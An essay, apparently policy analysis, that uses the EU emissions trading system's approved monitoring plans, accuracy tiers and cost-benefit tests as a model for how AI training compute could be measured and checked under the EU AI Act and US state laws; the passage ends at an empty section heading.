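# Approved monitoring plans and accuracy tiers in the EU emissions trading system as a model for monitoring AI compute

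## What emissions trading and AI compute rules each measure

The EU emissions trading system (EU ETS) is a market in permits to emit greenhouse gases. It began in 2005, covers around 40 percent of the EU's emissions, and requires power stations, steelworks, cement kilns and other large plants to account for each tonne they release. The market needs a trustworthy count of those tonnes, and two rules help provide it. A public authority must approve a measurement method before the plant's operator may use it, and the required accuracy rises with the plant's emissions.

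Several recent laws on artificial intelligence apply only to models whose training used more than a certain amount of computation. Developers calculate this amount themselves, largely by methods they choose. They could instead register a method with an authority before training starts, and the authority could ask for more precision on the largest models. None of the laws described below requires this, but the EU emissions trading system has used a similar approach for two decades.

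### The trading cycle

The EU caps the total emissions of the plants in the system and lowers the cap over time. Each allowance gives its holder the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which means one tonne of carbon dioxide or the amount of another gas, such as nitrous oxide, that has the same warming effect. On current plans, the supply of new allowances will end around 2039. Governments auction many of the allowances and give others away. Companies then trade them, so a company that cuts its emissions can sell the allowances it no longer needs.

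Three parties are involved in counting emissions. The operator is the company that runs an installation, the legal term for a covered plant. The competent authority is the national body that enforces the rules. The verifier is an accredited outside body that the operator hires and pays to check its figures.

From January to December, the operator monitors its emissions according to its monitoring plan, the approved document that sets out how it will determine them. It then writes an annual emissions report, has the verifier check it, and normally submits it to the competent authority by 31 March. By 30 September, it must surrender one allowance for every tonne it reported. An operator that surrenders too few pays a penalty of €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne it failed to cover, and still owes the allowances.

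Most operators calculate their emissions from the quantity and composition of the fuels and materials they use instead of measuring the gas directly. The reported tonnage is therefore an estimate. If an allowance costs €70 and a plant that emits one million tonnes a year understates its emissions by 1 percent, the operator keeps 10,000 allowances, worth €700,000, that it should have surrendered. If it overstates them by 1 percent, it loses the same amount. The value of an error depends on the allowance price, which has varied widely. Governments handed out too many allowances in the first trading period, and the price fell from a peak of about €30 in 2006 to about €1 in early 2007.

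### Training compute and the FLOP

Developers train an AI model by running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, a very large number of times. Each pass consists of simple arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the number of these operations used to train a model. It is a total, like the tonnes a plant emits in a year, and is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is a rate measured in operations per second.

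The three totals that matter in current law are 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second (a plausible figure for a good AI chip of the early 2020s), would perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. It would reach 10^23 FLOP in about seven hours, 10^25 in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290 days.

A figure for training compute means little without a stated rule about what counts. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or abandon a run and start again, and someone has to decide whether to count that work. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Its widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model whose outputs helped to train V3. They call this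 omission the distillation loophole, after the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. They found only two published sets of guidelines on such questions, and the two disagreed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would exclude the training of the model that supplied the outputs, while draft guidelines from the European Commission would include it.

Lawmakers use training compute partly because researchers have found that models improve fairly predictably as developers use more compute and data. Heim (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argues that it is the most suitable measure for a first filter because it correlates with capabilities and risks, can be quantified, is available early in a model's life, and can be checked by outsiders. Legislators who want to regulate the handful of companies at the frontier, and spare everyone else the paperwork, have few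 other measures with all of these properties. Capability tests, for example, can't be run until a model exists.

Heim also calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capabilities are an imperfect guide to risk and compute is a less direct one, so compute should be used to flag models for scrutiny but not to decide whether their risks are acceptable.

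The ETS measures almost exactly what it exists to limit, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted. Training compute, by contrast, is an input. Doubling it does not double a model's danger, and better training techniques let developers get more from the same number of operations each year. ETS operators must also surrender an allowance for every tonne they emit, whereas an extra operation changes a developer's legal obligations only if it takes the model over a threshold.

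### The thresholds in law

The European Union has two compute thresholds for AI models. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act. It helps determine whether a model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. It is only an indication, and the guidelines pair it with a condition about what the model can generate.

Article 51 of the Act itself sets the higher threshold. A general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model and take measures against its dangers. These include harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The developer can argue that a model above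 the threshold does not belong in the class, and the Commission can add a model below it.

In the United States, the thresholds in force are in state law. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations matters because chips can do some of the same work in whole-number arithmetic, which a strict count of FLOP would miss.

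New York's RAISE Act changed after the legislature passed it, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts extra duties on "large" frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must register with a new state office, which opened its online portal on 10 November 2026. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which surveys the rules in New York, California and Illinois.

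The federal government set a compute threshold before any state did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the reporting requirement.

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
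|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines on the EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP, if the model can also generate language, or images or video from text | Indicates a general-purpose model: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In use |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
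| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; registration and a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data) | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |

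The rules in the table do not all count the same things. A recital of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes its articles, includes the generation of synthetic training data in the cumulative total. California's definition lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. The same model could therefore have a larger total under the AI Act than under California's definition, even if both totals are calculated correctly.

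### Who produces the figure and who can check it

In all of these systems, the developer produces the compute figure. It knows how many chips it used and for how long, how large the model is and how much data it processed, while outsiders mostly have to infer these details. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also record the model's training compute in its technical documentation, which it hands over on request. The Commission's guidelines let the developer choose the method and accept an error margin of 30 percent.

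Until the summer of 2026 the Commission could do little if it doubted a figure. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the powers to enforce them began only a year later. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists these powers by article:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and obtain access to it for that purpose.
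- Article 93 lets it require corrective measures.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

The corrective measures can go as far as taking a model off the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer can also be fined for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

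Article 91 is probably the most useful of the four for checking a compute figure, because testing a finished model does not reveal how many operations went into its training. The Commission needs the developer's records for that. Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has limited capacity to study the answers, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). It also has no official technical standard to check a calculation against. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.

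New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A proposed successor to the RAISE Act would add independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). These auditors would somewhat resemble ETS verifiers, who check an operator's report against a plan that the competent authority has already approved. But auditors of training compute might have no approved plan to check against, and would then have to judge both the developer's method and its arithmetic after the fact.

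Casper and colleagues propose a partial remedy. They want developers to file an itemised, auditable account of their compute that justifies every estimate and exemption, and they suggest that regulators or standards bodies publish guidance on estimation methods and "tolerable error margins". Developers would explain and defend their method when they report the result, whereas under the emissions rules an authority approves the method first. The emissions rules also vary the permitted error with the size of the emitter, while the Commission's guidelines set one margin for every AI model. Should an authority approve a developer's method before the developer reports a number, and how exact should that number be?

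## Accuracy tiers and how they scale with emissions

The Commission's AI guidelines set a single margin of error, but in the emissions trading system the permitted error depends on how much a plant emits, how much of that comes from a particular fuel, and which quantity the operator is measuring. For the amount of fuel burned, it ranges from 7.5 percent down to 1.5 percent.

The binding rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), which the European Commission amended in 2020, 2023 and 2024. *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2025), the Commission's guidance for plant operators, explains these rules but has no legal force of its own. Some details may change, because the Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) promises "targeted simplifications" to the trading system.

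### What uncertainty means

For a fuel, the standard calculation is a multiplication:

emissions = quantity of fuel × net calorific value × emission factor × oxidation factor

The net calorific value is the energy that a tonne of the fuel gives off when it burns. The emission factor is the carbon dioxide released per unit of that energy, and the oxidation factor is the share of the fuel's carbon that burns. Another factor removes biomass that counts as zero-emission. A power station that burns 280,000 tonnes of coal a year, at 0.025 terajoules per tonne and 95 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule, emits about 665,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide if all the carbon burns.

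Any of these numbers could be wrong, so the regulation sets separate tiers for each. A tier is a defined level of accuracy or data quality for one quantity, and higher-numbered tiers are stricter.

The error in a measurement is the difference between the measured value and the true one. An operator never knows the error exactly, because calculating it would require the true value. Some error is random. If you weigh the same truck ten times, the readings will vary slightly, and precision is how closely they agree. Random errors largely cancel out over many loads. Bias is error that pushes every reading in the same direction. A weighbridge that adds 2 percent to every load may be very precise, but the annual total will be 2 percent too high however many trucks cross it.

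The regulation defines uncertainty as a range around the measured value, expressed as a percentage, that should contain the true value with 95 percent confidence. The range has to cover both random and systematic errors. *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2021), a European Commission companion document on uncertainty with the same title as the general guidance, gives the example of a plant that burns 280,000 tonnes of coal and must know that quantity to within 1.5 percent. The true figure should then lie within 4,200 tonnes of the measured one. For the power station above, that is about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide on either side.

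The confidence level matters when an operator reads a meter's specifications. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within one standard deviation of the reading only about 68 percent of the time. The operator must multiply the standard deviation by 1.96, usually rounded to 2, to get the uncertainty at 95 percent confidence before comparing it with a tier. A meter with a standard deviation of 1 percent therefore has an uncertainty of about 2 percent, which exceeds a 1.5 percent limit.

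The operator reports one number and surrenders allowances for it, however wide the permitted uncertainty range is. It can't report the bottom of the range to surrender fewer allowances. Article 7 of the regulation also forbids operators to determine their emissions in a systematically or knowingly inaccurate way, and requires them to reduce inaccuracies as far as possible. A small deliberate bias inside the permitted range would still be hard to spot from the annual total alone, which is one reason for an authority to check the method as well as the result.

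### Classifying the plant and its fuels

To find the tiers it must meet, an operator first classifies its plant by average annual emissions:

| Class of installation | Average annual emissions (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) |
|---|---|
| Low emissions (a subset of category A) | Less than 25,000 |
| Category A | Up to 50,000 |
| Category B | More than 50,000, up to 500,000 |
| Category C | More than 500,000 |

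Operators normally calculate the average from their verified emissions in the previous trading period, so for the period that began in 2021 they used their figures for 2013 to 2020. The average excludes emissions from biomass that counts as zero-emission. It includes carbon dioxide that the plant captures and sends elsewhere, because it is meant to show how much gas the operator has to track on the site.

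If a plant's past average no longer reflects its emissions, the operator makes a cautious estimate of future emissions. In the European Commission's example, a plant averaging 349,000 tonnes a year adds a heat and power unit that should emit about 200,000 tonnes a year. The new estimate is 549,000 tonnes, which moves the plant from category B to category C. The plant stays in category C when it later starts capturing 100,000 tonnes a year for underground storage.

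A plant does not necessarily change class after one unusual year. An operator that exceeds a limit can keep its existing monitoring plan if it satisfies the competent authority that it stayed within the limit for the previous five years and will not exceed it again. Without this rule, a plant that emits around 50,000 tonnes a year might have to replace its meters after a cold winter.

The operator then classifies its source streams, which are the fuels and materials whose use causes emissions. It may select some small ones as "minor" or "de minimis", and the rest are major.

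- Minor source streams must together account for less than 5,000 tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide a year, or less than 10 percent of the plant's total up to a maximum of 100,000 tonnes, whichever is greater.
- De minimis source streams must together account for less than 1,000 tonnes, or less than 2 percent of the total up to a maximum of 20,000 tonnes, whichever is greater.

The fixed amounts help small plants, while the maximums stop a very large plant from treating a substantial source as trivial:

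| Plant's total emissions (tonnes) | Combined limit for minor streams (tonnes) | Combined limit for de minimis streams (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| 5,000,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

Because the limits apply to the combined total, an operator gains nothing by dividing one large fuel supply into many small source streams. At steelworks and other sites that track carbon going in and coming out, the carbon that leaves in the product adds to the total used for classification, although it reduces the plant's emissions.

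### The tiers

For fuel quantities, each tier is a limit on uncertainty over the whole calendar year. For the emission factor, each tier specifies where the number comes from:

| Tier | Maximum uncertainty of the fuel quantity | Source of the emission factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | A general default value |
| 2 | 5% | A more specific default value, such as one from the national greenhouse gas inventory, or an established proxy |
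| 3 | 2.5% | Laboratory analysis, or a tested correlation with something easier to measure |
| 4 | 1.5% | No such tier |

An operator meets a tier in the fuel-quantity column with any meter that is accurate enough, but meets a tier in the emission-factor column by following a procedure. A default value for coal might be an average across several types burned in a country. An operator may use a laboratory result only for the batch or delivery period from which the sample came. The laboratory result is normally more accurate than the default, but the tier does not set a maximum percentage error for it.

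The tiers for net calorific value similarly range from default values to analysis. For the oxidation factor, any plant may use tier 1 and assume that all the carbon burns. This is a safe default for the regulator because, if some carbon remains in the ash, the assumption overstates emissions.

The class of the plant and the class of the source stream together determine the required tier:

| Class of installation | Major source streams | Minor source streams | De minimis source streams |
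|---|---|---|---|
| Category C | Highest tier | Highest tier, with more room for exceptions | Cautious estimate |
| Category B | Highest tier | Highest tier, with more room for exceptions | Cautious estimate |
| Category A | A lower set of tiers in Annex V of the regulation | The same lower set, with more room for exceptions | Cautious estimate |
| Low emissions | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Cautious estimate |

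In the last row and the last column, the operator must use a higher tier if it can do so without additional effort. Plants in every category may use the lower set of tiers for the calculation factors of standard commercial fuels, such as gas oil and kerosene, because the energy content of these fuels varies very little.

The required tier for a major fuel is therefore the same in categories B and C. A plant that emits 60,000 tonnes a year starts with the same 1.5 percent uncertainty limit as one that emits 6 million. But if the operator shows that the required tier is technically infeasible or would cost more than it is worth, a category C plant may drop one tier and a category B plant two. The permitted uncertainty can then reach 2.5 percent in category C and 5 percent in category B, not counting temporary exceptions.

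### Proving that a meter is good enough

The operator sends the competent authority an uncertainty assessment along with its monitoring plan, except at low-emission plants. The assessment covers the meter's specified uncertainty, the uncertainty of its calibration, and any conditions of use that might make the meter less reliable. Calibration means comparing the meter's readings with a reference standard of known accuracy.

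Many things can affect a reading, including bubbles in a liquid, dust on a conveyor belt, vibration, wind and corrosion. The European Commission remarks that an uncertainty assessment "never ends" for an ambitious researcher, so it offers operators several shortcuts.

Operators can show a meter's uncertainty most easily when the meter is under legal metrological control, the system by which governments check instruments used in trade, such as meters that measure fuel for sale. National law sets a maximum permissible error for such a meter in service (in everyday use), and the operator can use this limit as the meter's uncertainty without further proof. The limit in service is usually twice the limit in the meter's official test, a factor based on experience with such instruments and not on statistics. Another authority already checks these meters, so the emissions regulator would gain little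 by checking them again.

For other meters, the operator can use the maximum permissible error that the manufacturer specifies for the meter in service. The operator must show that the specification lists suitable operating conditions, that the meter works within them, that a competent person calibrates it regularly, and that the plant has procedures for maintaining it and handling its data.

Operators can also use calibration results, multiplying the uncertainty found in calibration by an adjustment factor that allows for rougher conditions in the plant. The Commission recommends a factor of 2 where there is no better information. With that factor, a calibrated uncertainty of 0.7 percent becomes 1.4 percent and meets tier 4, while 0.9 percent becomes 1.8 percent and meets only tier 3. If no shortcut shows that the meter reaches the required tier, the operator can assess every important source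 of uncertainty.

Uncertainty varies considerably with the type of meter. The Commission lists cautious values for common instruments, for operators without more specific information. For a turbine meter measuring gas, the value is 1.5 percent when the flow is at least 20 percent of the meter's range and 3 percent when it is lower. For an ultrasonic gas meter, it is 2 percent, or 4 percent if the meter clamps onto the outside of the pipe. For a diaphragm meter, it is 4.5 percent at normal flows and 7.5 percent at low ones.

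These values do not include drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as an instrument ages or corrodes. An operator with no data on drift should assume an extra 5 to 7.5 percent. For the turbine meter, the original 1.5 percent and 5 percent for drift combine to about 5.2 percent, which meets only tier 1. Good calibration records can help as much as a better meter, because they let the operator replace this pessimistic assumption with evidence.

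An operator can use invoices or readings from its fuel supplier instead of its own meter if the supplier's meter meets the required tier and is at least as reliable as any meter the operator has. If it uses invoices, the two companies must be independent of each other. This arrangement is common for natural gas, where buyer and seller both have a financial interest in the measurement.

After the plan is approved, the operator must still compare the adjusted calibration results with the limit for its tier at least once a year and after every calibration. If a meter exceeds the limit, the operator must correct the problem promptly and tell the competent authority. The verifier checks that the information used in the uncertainty calculation is valid.

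### A plant that emits 200,000 tonnes

Consider a plant that emits 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from gas, oil and diesel. With average emissions at that level, it belongs in category B. Its limits are 20,000 tonnes for minor source streams and 4,000 tonnes for de minimis ones, so the operator can classify its fuels as follows:

| Fuel | Emissions (tonnes) | Class | Uncertainty of the fuel quantity | Uncertainty (tonnes of CO2) |
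|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 160,000 | Major | 1.5% | 2,400 |
| Oil | 39,100 | Major | 5% | 1,955 |
| Diesel | 900 | De minimis | Cautious estimate | Not included |

The gas meter meets tier 4, as required. The oil meter reaches only tier 2, two levels below the requirement, so the operator needs the competent authority's permission to use it. A cautious estimate is enough for the diesel, which might run an emergency generator.

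To combine the uncertainties of gas and oil, the operator squares each one in tonnes, adds the squares, and takes the square root:

√(2,400² + 1,955²) ≈ 3,100 tonnes

This is about 1.55 percent of the plant's 200,000 tonnes. It is smaller than the simple sum of 4,355 tonnes because the errors are independent. A gas meter that reads too high does not make the oil meter more likely to do the same, so the two errors sometimes partly cancel.

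Squaring also makes the largest uncertainty dominate the result. If the operator replaced the oil meter with one accurate to 1.5 percent, the combined figure would fall to about 2,470 tonnes, or 1.24 percent. If instead the gas meter were accurate only to 5 percent, the figure would rise to about 8,240 tonnes, or 4.1 percent. Even if the 900 tonnes from diesel were uncertain by 100 percent, the total uncertainty would be 1.61 percent instead of 1.55, so there would be little point in buying an expensive diesel meter.

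The 1.55 percent covers only the quantities of gas and oil. The plant's reported emissions are less certain because the emission factors and calorific values are also uncertain, even when they are official default values. Suppose the emission factor for the gas were uncertain by 1 percent. When quantities are multiplied, the same formula applies to their percentage uncertainties, so the uncertainty of the gas emissions would rise from 1.5 to 1.8 percent, and that of the whole plant to about 1.74 percent.

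An operator can meter its fuel accurately and still miss a higher tier because it overlooked another source of uncertainty. The European Commission describes an operator that receives 750,000 litres of gas oil a year from tank trucks, whose meters are accurate to 0.5 percent. After allowing for the fuel in its storage tank at the start and end of the year, it knows the volume to within 0.21 percent. But the operator must report tonnes, and it knows the density of the oil only to within 3 percent, so the uncertainty in tonnes is just over 3 percent. A better density measurement could move the operator up a tier, but better truck meters would not.

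The formula also fails when errors are not independent. If a plant weighs every batch of coal on the same belt scale and the scale reads 2 percent high, the annual total will also be 2 percent too high. The operator then has to add the uncertainties directly. If the gas and oil errors in the 200,000-tonne plant always moved together, the combined uncertainty would be the full 4,355 tonnes, or 2.2 percent. No formula of this kind allows for a fuel the operator forgot to include or a number typed in the wrong column. The monitoring rules deal with those risks through internal controls and outside verification.

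The operator of this plant would not normally need to calculate the 1.55 percent, because the tiers apply to each quantity separately. The regulation limits the uncertainty of a whole plant's emissions only when the operator can't reach even tier 1 for some source and uses a method outside the tier system, called a fall-back methodology. The limit is then 7.5 percent for category A, 5 percent for category B and 2.5 percent for category C.

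In one of the Commission's examples, a category A plant emits 35,000 tonnes from gas, with an uncertainty of 2 percent, and 12,000 tonnes from another source, with an uncertainty of 18 percent. The combined uncertainty is 4.8 percent, so the plant passes. The Commission again leaves out the uncertainty of the default factors for simplicity, but notes in a footnote that an operator should include it.

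### Why the requirement rises with size

The European Commission says that a "basic philosophy" of the system is that operators should monitor the largest emissions most accurately. A small percentage error at a large plant can amount to more tonnes than a larger percentage error at a small plant. For example, a 1 percent error at a plant that emits a million tonnes a year is 10,000 tonnes, five times as much as a 10 percent error at a plant that emits 20,000 tonnes.

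Higher tiers generally cost more to meet, and the cost of a better meter or a laboratory contract does not rise in proportion to the emissions measured. A regulator that wants the most reliable total for a given amount of spending will therefore ask large plants to improve first. The same reasoning justifies strict metering of a plant's main fuel and a rough estimate for its emergency generator. But it depends on every tonne of emissions having a price, and not every FLOP has one.

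Errors at small plants are also more likely to cancel each other out. If 100 plants each emit 10,000 tonnes with an uncertainty of 10 percent, or 1,000 tonnes, and their errors are independent, the formula gives a combined uncertainty of 10,000 tonnes. This is 1 percent of their million-tonne total, the same as for a single million-tonne plant that measures its emissions to within 1 percent. The authority can therefore accept less accurate measurement at each small plant and still have a good figure for their total emissions.

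For a small operator, a 10 percent error in reported emissions changes its carbon bill by 10 percent, and a neighbour's error in the opposite direction does not offset this. The lower accuracy requirements save the operator money on meters but increase its risk of paying for tonnes it did not emit.

The tiers also do not equalize uncertainty in tonnes across plants. With a limit of 1.5 percent on its main fuel, a plant emitting 60,000 tonnes could be off by about 900 tonnes, while one emitting 6 million tonnes could be off by 90,000. To hold the larger plant to 900 tonnes, the authority would have to require an uncertainty of 0.015 percent, far below that of any instrument on the Commission's list. The requirements stop tightening at the limit of what good industrial meters can achieve.

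Errors among small plants tend to cancel out when they are independent, but plants that use the same default value share any error in it. If all 100 small plants used the same emission factor and it was 10 percent too low, their combined emissions would be understated by 100,000 tonnes, ten times the uncertainty in the example above. Better meters would not fix this, because someone would have to notice that the factor itself was wrong. Operators may use default values only from sources listed in the regulation, some of which need the competent authority's agreement.

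## When an operator may miss a tier, and how it must improve

The oil meter in the 200,000-tonne plant is accurate to 5 percent, but the rules require 1.5 percent. To keep the meter, the operator must convince the competent authority that meeting the requirement would be either technically infeasible or unreasonably expensive. The authority considers this claim when approving the monitoring plan.

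### How far the excuses reach

Both excuses have a limit, which depends on the class of the plant. For the quantity of a major fuel, the limits are:

| Class of installation | Tier normally required | Lowest tier with an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Category C | Tier 4 (1.5%) | Tier 3 (2.5%) |
| Category B | Tier 4 (1.5%) | Tier 2 (5%) |
| Category A, gas and liquid fuels | Tier 2 (5%) | Tier 1 (7.5%) |
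| Category A, solid fuels | Tier 1 (7.5%) | Tier 1 (7.5%) |

For a minor source stream, an operator with a valid excuse can go down to tier 1 in any class.

An operator that can't reach even the lowest tier in the table for a major fuel may ask for more time. The authority can accept a tier as low as tier 1 for an agreed transitional period, provided the operator submits an improvement plan showing how and by when it will reach the normal minimum.

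The oil meter is already at the limit for category B. If the plant expanded into category C, the operator would need at least tier 3 for its oil and could use a 5 percent meter only during a transitional period.

### Technical infeasibility

Under Article 17 of the monitoring regulation, the operator submits a justification, and the authority assesses whether the operator has, or can get, the technical resources to meet the requirement in the time available. There is no formula for this assessment.

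Suppose an accurate flow meter needs a long straight section of pipe in front of it, and the plant has no room for one. That problem may last as long as the building does. Now suppose the operator can install the meter only when the whole plant is shut down, and the next shutdown is two years away. An authority could reasonably accept that excuse, but only until the shutdown.

If an operator could meet the required tier by rebuilding much of its plant, its objection is about cost, and the regulation has a separate test for that.

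### The cost test

Article 18 treats a cost as unreasonable when it exceeds the benefit, and defines the benefit of a more accurate fuel measurement as follows:

benefit = (current uncertainty − uncertainty limit of the new tier) × average annual emissions from the source stream × reference price

The average covers the three most recent years. The product of the first two terms is called the improvement factor and is measured in tonnes. The reference price is €80 per allowance, up from €20 before the Commission amended the regulation in 2023.

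For the oil stream, which emits 39,100 tonnes a year, moving from 5 percent to 1.5 percent gives:

(5% − 1.5%) × 39,100 tonnes × €80 ≈ €109,500 a year

At the old price, the benefit would have been about €27,400.

The operator compares this with the extra annual cost of the better measurement. It has to spread the price of equipment over its economic lifetime, because almost any meter would seem unreasonably expensive if its full price were compared with one year's benefit. Suppose a new metering system costs €300,000, lasts ten years, and adds €10,000 a year in calibration and maintenance. Its annual cost is then €40,000, leaving aside interest. At €20 per allowance the operator had a valid excuse not to buy the system, but at €80 it has to buy it. The threshold is about €29.

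The change in the reference price affected medium-sized source streams most. For a €40,000 system with the same gain in accuracy, an operator could formerly avoid the expense on any stream emitting less than about 57,100 tonnes a year, but the cut-off is now about 14,300 tonnes. Operators must now pay for the system on streams between those two figures, although the meter and the tier have not changed.

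Even if tier 4 costs too much, tier 3 might not. For the oil stream, reaching 2.5 percent would be worth €78,200 a year, so a cheaper meter that achieves it could easily pass the test. An operator that has compared costs and benefits only for tier 4 has not justified staying at tier 2.

When an operator replaces a default emission factor with laboratory analysis, the data should improve, but nobody can say in advance by how much. For such improvements, the regulation sets the improvement factor at 1 percent of the average annual emissions of the source streams concerned. The same rule covers more frequent sampling, more frequent calibration, and better data control.

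If the oil in the example is heavy fuel oil, whose composition varies more than that of standard commercial fuels, the operator would normally have to analyse it. The benefit would be 391 tonnes times €80:

| Improvement to the oil stream | Improvement factor (tonnes) | Annual benefit at €20 | Annual benefit at €80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel quantity from 5% to 2.5% | 977.5 | €19,550 | €78,200 |
| Fuel quantity from 5% to 1.5% | 1,368.5 | €27,370 | €109,480 |
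| Laboratory analysis instead of default values | 391 | €7,820 | €31,280 |

A laboratory contract costing €15,000 a year would therefore have been unreasonable at the old price and is reasonable at the new one.

Costs below €4,000 a year for most plants, or €1,000 for low-emission plants, never count as unreasonable. These thresholds are double the earlier ones. They apply to the total cost of a plant's improvements in the year, so an operator can't refuse five small improvements one at a time. They matter mainly for small source streams. Improving the measurement of a 1,000-tonne stream from 5 percent to 1.5 percent is worth only €2,800 by the formula, but if it costs €3,500 and the plant makes no other improvements that year, the operator must still pay.

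### What the formula values

The formula is closer to a convention than an estimate of the money at stake. It prices all 1,368.5 tonnes by which the oil meter's uncertainty range would shrink on either side, but most errors are much smaller than the edge of the range. If they follow a bell curve, the average size of the error, ignoring its direction, would fall by only about 557 tonnes, worth about €44,600 at €80 a tonne. The formula gives nearly two and a half times as much.

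If the meter has no bias, it is as likely to overstate emissions as to understate them, so over many years neither the operator nor the public gains on average from the errors. On a strict accounting, a better meter might then be worth nothing. The generous valuation still seems defensible, because the authority can't be sure that a meter has no bias, and a biased meter could be wrong by nearly the full amount in the same direction each year. But the €109,500 is not an estimate of revenue lost because of the current meter.

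The formula uses the uncertainty that the operator currently achieves, which may be better than the limit of its current tier. Suppose the operator's calibration records showed that the oil meter was accurate to 2.6 percent. The operator would still be in tier 2, but the benefit of reaching 1.5 percent would drop to about €34,400, so the €40,000 cost of the system would become unreasonable. Reaching tier 3 would be worth only about €3,100, but the operator would still have to do it if an adjustment costing less than €4,000 were enough.

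This gives the operator a reason to argue that its existing meter is good. An authority should check the claim, but an operator that can prove its meter is good does have less to gain from replacing it.

The reference price does not follow the market. When the Commission first adopted the figure of €20 in 2012, allowances cost less than €10, so the test required operators to spend more than the market price would have justified. By February 2023 allowances had briefly passed €100, but the figure was still €20. The current figure of €80 is close to recent prices, which were around €75 in June 2026 (Terra Daily, *Battle heats up over EU carbon market reform*) and about €85 later in the year (Euractiv, *Un député européen souhaite faciliter la décarbonisation industrielle à court terme*).

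At those prices, the benefit for the oil stream would be about €102,600 and €116,300. The difference would change few decisions about meters. A fixed price also spares operators from redoing the test whenever the market moves, which would be a nuisance for equipment that lasts ten years, but someone has to remember to update the price.

### When no tier works

The fall-back methodology is for sources that can't reach even tier 1. A plant might release gas through several irregular vents, with no practical way to meter the flow or calculate it from the input materials. For such a source, the operator may use any method the authority approves.

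The operator must first show that each of the two ordinary approaches is technically infeasible or unreasonably expensive for that source: calculating emissions from fuels and materials at tier 1 or better, and measuring the gas directly. The operator must then show that the uncertainty of the whole plant's annual emissions stays within the limit for its class. It must repeat the uncertainty assessment every year, following a recognised international standard, and include the results in its annual emissions report.

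This extra calculation makes the fall-back more work than the tiers, but the limit can be lenient. Suppose a category C plant emits 600,000 tonnes a year, 560,000 of them from fuels measured to within 1.5 percent. Its total uncertainty is limited to 2.5 percent, or 15,000 tonnes. The well-measured fuels contribute 8,400 tonnes of uncertainty, and the formula for combining independent errors allows about 12,400 tonnes from the remaining source. Because that source emits only 40,000 tonnes, its uncertainty could be as high as 31 percent.

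If the difficult source emitted 200,000 tonnes instead, its uncertainty could be no more than about 6.9 percent, before counting any uncertainty in the emission factors. The limit for the whole plant therefore allows more uncertainty for a small source than for a large one. Poor meters on the main fuels also reduce the uncertainty allowed for the difficult source.

A broken meter is a different problem because it only temporarily prevents the operator from using its approved method. In the meantime, the operator must use the highest tier it can still achieve or, if it can't apply any tier, a conservative estimate, meaning one designed not to understate emissions. It must also notify the authority without undue delay and promptly restore the approved method. The operator has a reason to repair the meter, since a conservative estimate usually requires it to surrender some extra allowances.

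### Improvement reports

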